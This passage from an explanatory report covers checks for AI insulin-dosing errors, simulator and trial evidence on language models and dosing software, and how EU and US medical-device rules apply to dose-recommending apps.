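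Recalculating the dose would catch the error. The model's own correction was 0.06 U, and 15 minutes of background insulin adds about 0.09 U. That makes 0.15 U before subtracting insulin on board, but the model's answer was 0.75 U. Only the meal could justify the difference, and the model had no information about how much the child ate. A rule that required the meal size would have stopped the calculation.

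Comparing the answer with the printed record would flag the 72B model's readings, if that record is the right one. In that case the lockout would also apply, because the true glucose would be 96 and falling. If the readings came from a separate run, the comparison might show no error.

### Errors and checks side by side

The table assumes recalculation uses the person's correct settings and recorded insulin. "Partly" means the check catches some cases. The entries are based on how each check works, not on a trial comparing them. The table omits review by a second model or a human because either might catch any of these errors, but not reliably.

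| Error | Recalculate the dose | Compare with the record | Require doses and meals | Change one fact | Ask several times | Fixed safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Large doses only |
| Wrong correction factor or daily total | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Large doses only |
| Misquoted reading or time | Yes, if it changes the dose | Yes | No | No | Partly | Large doses only |
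| Last change mistaken for the trend | Only if the formula includes the trend | No | No | Yes | Partly | Only near low glucose |
| Earlier insulin missing from the question | No | No | Yes, if the user remembers it | No | No | Only with the pump's own record |
| Earlier insulin supplied but ignored | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Dose that does not follow from the calculation | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Large doses only |

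## What testing and approval does a dosing system need?

A dosing system needs several kinds of test, because checking individual doses does not show how it performs over a night or a week, or in people unlike those its developers had in mind. In Europe and the United States, medical device law also covers software that recommends insulin doses to patients.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
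|---|---|---|
| Set of questions | Whether a single answer is right | What happens after the person takes the dose |
| Closed-loop simulation | How doses and glucose affect each other over hours or days | Anything missing from the simulator |
| Real records | How a new program's doses differ from a trusted program's | How the person would have responded |
| Supervised trial | What happens to real people | Rare harms, and people the trial excluded |

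Suppose a system gives 0.2 U too much background insulin every hour. At a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, each error lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL, so every answer would pass on a question set that allows a small margin. But if insulin acts evenly over four hours, eight hours of these errors would take a sleeping person from 120 mg/dL to 55, with 0.3 U still to act.

A system that reads glucose every hour and cuts insulin as glucose falls could make the same error and do little harm. Both systems would score the same on single questions, but a closed-loop simulation would show the difference because each dose changes the next glucose reading.

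Simulators have their own gaps. The one in the Oxford study covers food and insulin but not exercise or illness, and its virtual patients never forget a dose. Simulated meals can also be unrealistically regular. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* simulated the Trio dosing program with lunches that all contained between 54 and 66 grams of carbohydrate.

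Real records include the irregular meals and exercise that simulators miss. In the same project, the old and new versions of Trio's program ran side by side for eight users, but the new version could not affect their insulin. Across 736,480 runs of the program's four main parts, the results differed in 0.01% to 1.22% of runs, depending on the part. This method, called shadow execution, shows where two programs' results differ but not how the new doses would have affected users.

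Replay tries to estimate that. It first works out how much glucose must have come from everything except insulin:

added glucose = change in glucose + insulin that acted × correction factor

If glucose rose by 4 mg/dL in five minutes while 0.1 U of insulin acted, and one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the added glucose is 4 + 5 = 9 mg/dL. The researchers then feed the same added glucose to each version of the program and compare the results. But the estimate includes sensor noise and any error in the person's correction factor. The replay also assumes the person would behave the same way with each version. If someone ate sugar at 3 am to treat a low, that sugar stays in the replay even if the new program would have prevented the low.

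The paper therefore uses replay only to compare versions, and it distinguishes equivalence between versions from absolute safety. The old version's clinical record can support a new version that behaves like it, but a chatbot that suggests insulin doses has no earlier version with such a record.

Updates can cause harm even when they correct a mistake, because people adjust their settings to compensate for a program's faults. Chatbot users may not know about an update. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, warn that vendors update models silently and that arrangements for monitoring these changes are immature.

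### Language models in charge of a simulated pump

In *DiabAgent*, Li and colleagues tested language models under more realistic conditions, using a simulator that adds exercise, illness, alcohol, stress, leaking infusion sites and inaccurate sensors. Its 32 scenarios produce 212 tasks, each lasting 72 hours in the main test. However, no scenario centres on a person who forgets an injection or takes one without recording it.

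Each model worked as an agent, able to act through software tools as well as write text. Once an hour, it received sensor readings, its own record of doses, and estimates of insulin on board and carbohydrate still being absorbed, but no reports of meals or exercise. It could then take one action, such as giving insulin, changing the background rate, requesting a fingerstick, replacing the infusion set, giving the person carbohydrate, or waiting.

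The model had to explain each choice and specify which events should trigger an early review, up to six times a day. It also kept notes on how the person responded. The simulated pump rejected commands outside its limits.

Li and colleagues scored each task out of 100:

score = 0.50 × time in target + 0.35 × hypoglycaemia score + 0.15 × stability score

The target range was 72–144 mg/dL, narrower than the usual 70–180. The hypoglycaemia score is 100 if glucose never drops below 70 mg/dL and falls to zero if glucose is below that level 15% of the time.

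| Controller | Decision interval | Overall score | Time in target (%) | Hypoglycaemia score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6 | 97.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6 | 96.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6 | 96.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0 | 96.8 |
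| Basal-bolus with extra rules | 15 min | 63.6 | 38.4 | 95.0 |
| Basal-bolus | 15 min | 61.2 | 33.8 | 94.5 |

Only Claude scored higher than OpenAPS, the open-source dosing program, and Claude's lead may depend on how often OpenAPS makes a decision. OpenAPS gained 2.8 points when it decided every 15 minutes instead of every 30, more than Claude's lead of 2.3. Elsewhere in the study, closed-loop software built on OpenAPS ran every five minutes, and at that interval OpenAPS might have matched Claude's score. But when OpenAPS decided only once an hour, it scored 63.2, below all five models.

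The basal-bolus controllers were easier to beat because they give meal insulin only when someone reports a meal, and nobody reported meals in the main test.

The hypoglycaemia scores imply that glucose was below 70 mg/dL for an average of about six minutes a day with Claude and eight with OpenAPS. The score counts 45 mg/dL the same as 69, so it does not show which controller caused the more dangerous lows.

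### When the sensor or the pump is wrong

Claude handled a faulty sensor well in one case. A nine-year-old girl took her mealtime insulin, missed breakfast and then exercised. Her sensor read too high, showing about 94 mg/dL when a fingerstick gave 50. Claude gave her carbohydrate, and the next morning it still took the fault into account and requested another fingerstick. With Claude, she spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11.0% under OpenAPS, but she still had lows on more than one day.

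Claude did much worse with a leaking infusion site. An adolescent girl was receiving only 15% of the insulin her pump delivered, and her sensor sometimes read too high as well. Claude took almost 13 hours to replace the infusion set, which fixed the leak. When the leak returned on the second and third days, Claude attributed its effects to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 doses in 72 hours and never replaced the set again. The girl's glucose was in the target range 10.7% of the time, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS.

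Her hypoglycaemia score was still a perfect 100. In a real person, a long shortage of insulin could lead to ketoacidosis, which the scoring formula does not include. The extra doses could also have caused severe hypoglycaemia if the insulin had been reaching her and the sensor had been reading too high.

Claude benefited much more from extra information than from deciding more often. In a separate test with a leaking infusion site, it scored 55.2 when deciding every hour with no reports from the person. Adding the time and size of each meal raised the score to 60.1, and adding written descriptions of events raised it to 98.4. Without reports, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours raised the score only from 51.6 to 62.1. Each figure comes from a single run with one virtual patient, but the pattern resembles the caregiver study, where models gave safer advice when the prompt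 mentioned a recent dose.

Claude also did better when conventional closed-loop software adjusted the background insulin. In three test cases, the combination scored 3.6 to 13.4 points higher than the software alone. This suggests leaving frequent adjustments to the software and using a language model to interpret reports and look for unusual causes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their simulator and real bodies limit how far their results apply to patients.

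### Does safety carry over to other patients?

A controller can also look safe only because its developers tested it on the same patients they used to build it. In a January 2026 study, Kwon and colleagues built controllers with eight reinforcement-learning methods designed to respect safety limits. They trained each controller on one simulated patient, then tested it without further training on nine others of the same age group and diabetes type.

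With seven of the methods, time in range averaged 83–89% on the training patients and 74–78% on the new ones, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. With the eighth, it was under 40% on both. Training on one patient is a severe test, and training on a more varied group would probably narrow the gap. But a company that adjusts a chatbot's prompt until it works for a few test patients could be misled in the same way.

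Simple safety rules did not reliably solve the problem and often made glucose control worse. Large corrections for high glucose caused lows, the rules then called for food, and glucose rose again.

The forecasting check that Kwon and colleagues tested did better, and it has a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time. If the check allows only doses for which forecast glucose stays at or above 80 mg/dL, actual glucose will stay at or above 70 mg/dL throughout the forecast period at least 95% of the time.

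That guarantee depends on how accurate the forecasts are. In the simulator, two-hour forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.8 mg/dL. On real records, the conventional network in the prompt-wording study was typically off by 13.8 mg/dL when predicting the lowest glucose level in the next half hour. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

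### Trials of dosing software in people

Several randomised trials have found that software can adjust insulin successfully, but none tested a free-form chatbot. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* tested iNCDSS, a machine-learning system that calculates hospital patients' doses for the next day from their records. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested an Alexa smart speaker that helped people adjust background insulin at home. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* tested an app that gave weekly dose recommendations to people with type 1 diabetes, and measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months.

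| | iNCDSS | Voice assistant | Weekly app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes | 32 adults with type 2 diabetes | 84 adults with type 1 diabetes |
| Length | 5 days | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Comparison | Senior endocrinologists | Usual care | Standard dose calculator |
| Main result | In range 76.4% of the time, against 73.6% | Best dose reached in 15 days, against more than 56 | HbA1c fell from 8.6% to 8.1%, against 8.6% to 8.5% |
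| Lows | Between 54 and 70 mg/dL for 3.3% of the time, against 3.1% | 11 mild episodes, against 10 | No severe episodes reported |

The iNCDSS trial aimed to show that the system was not much worse than the doctors, and it succeeded. Time in range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the system, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The whole interval was above −6, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

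No one in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 75 people assigned to the system, the true risk during a five-day stay could still be as high as 4%. The patients ate standard hospital meals, and the trial excluded pregnant women and people with severe kidney disease or severe infections. Physicians reviewed every recommendation and accepted 752 of 760, which could mean that the advice was good, that they rarely questioned it, or both.

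The voice assistant used AI for conversation, while fixed rules set the dose. A clinician chose the starting dose, the glucose goal and the instructions for changing the dose. Each day, the assistant asked about recent insulin and fasting glucose and applied those instructions. Nayak and colleagues call the system "rules based and deterministic", so the same answers always led to the same dose. Its users averaged 7.3 dose changes, compared with 1.6 in the other group. The trial therefore supports frequent adjustment under a sound protocol, but it does not show that an AI model can choose doses.

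News coverage can easily blur that distinction. diaTribe's *Can an AI Chatbot Revolutionize Insulin Dosing?* calls the voice assistant an AI chatbot, though it also advises against using any AI tool for insulin dosing. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, notes that "AI-assisted" covers many different methods.

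A general chatbot differs from these programs in ways that affect safety. It accepts questions that lack necessary information and may not prompt the user for it. It can give different doses for the same record, as the test of the pump-settings app showed. People may ask it for a correction dose an hour after their last injection, whereas the trial programs made recommendations once a day or week, which left time to see the effect before the next change.

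Kishore and Navaneethan found no randomised trial up to December 2025 that tested a foundation model in diabetes care. Foundation models are large models trained for general use, including the language models behind chatbots. The search was not exhaustive. It did find one planned trial of a language-model tool for managing diabetes, high blood pressure and cholesterol, which had not started recruiting by August 2026.

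### European and American rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation divides devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Anything above class I needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

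An insulin overdose can be fatal, so a literal reading of Rule 11 could put a dose calculator in class III. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, criticises the rule because it can classify software by how bad the harm could be, regardless of how likely that harm is. According to RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR IVDR new guidance*, the official guidance also considers how much the information matters to the decision and how ill the patient is.

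That guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU member states. *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11, 2019) lists software that recommends insulin doses to a patient as medical device software, whether the patient uses a pump, pen or syringe. The guidance is not legally binding. A June 2025 revision added explanations of intended purpose and Rule 11, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026).

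In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It supports health professionals and does not advise patients directly.
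- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that recommends insulin doses to patients fails the third condition. The FDA (2026, version dated 29 January) gives the example of a program that calculates a mealtime dose from carbohydrate, glucose and planned activity. The program counts as a device because it is for patients and supports an urgent decision. A series of CGM readings counts as a pattern, so software that analyses them for a doctor is a device too. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some lower-risk software, so not every device needs approval before sale, but this dose calculator is among the products it intends to focus on.

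Law firms disagree about how much the FDA changed its policies in January 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that most existing policies remain. The revised guidance clearly keeps insulin advice to patients under device rules.

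### Apps that pass the question to a chatbot

Some apps prepare a person's glucose and insulin data for a general-purpose chatbot and disclaim responsibility for the advice. People disagree about whether this keeps the apps outside the medical device rules. A developer can argue that the app only transfers data, the chatbot gives the advice and the user decides. Under European guidance, software that only stores or transmits data is not a medical device, which gives this argument some support. According to OpenRegulatory, whether the rules apply depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does.

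But a disclaimer is only one of those claims. MDCG's definition of intended purpose also covers labels, instructions and advertising, so an app advertised as improving insulin settings could still be a medical device. The pump-settings app that Street tested also did more than transfer data. It supplied the prompts and showed the user which settings to change. These functions use one person's data to guide treatment, which fits MDCG's description of a medical device.

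A company that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims for it may fall outside the rules, even if people use it to choose insulin doses. Under the guidance, the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a medical device, so an unregulated chatbot could recommend the same dangerous dose as a regulated calculator.

Professional advice can cover uses that device law may not. In the January 2026 DTN-UK statement, Street writes that general-purpose models "cannot safely provide definitive medical advice or insulin dosing recommendations", but accepts that they may help with first estimates of carbohydrate and with finding patterns in glucose data. Street also tells people to review any insulin changes that AI suggests, which is realistic because some will ask it for dosing advice anyway. But the studies of lay readers and doctors suggest that people will miss some convincing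 errors when they do this.

Treating these apps as medical devices would also create a practical problem for developers who let users choose any chatbot. EU rules require clinical evidence for a device's medical claims, and recommendations differed between models in Street's test, so these developers would need evidence for each model and new evidence whenever one changed.
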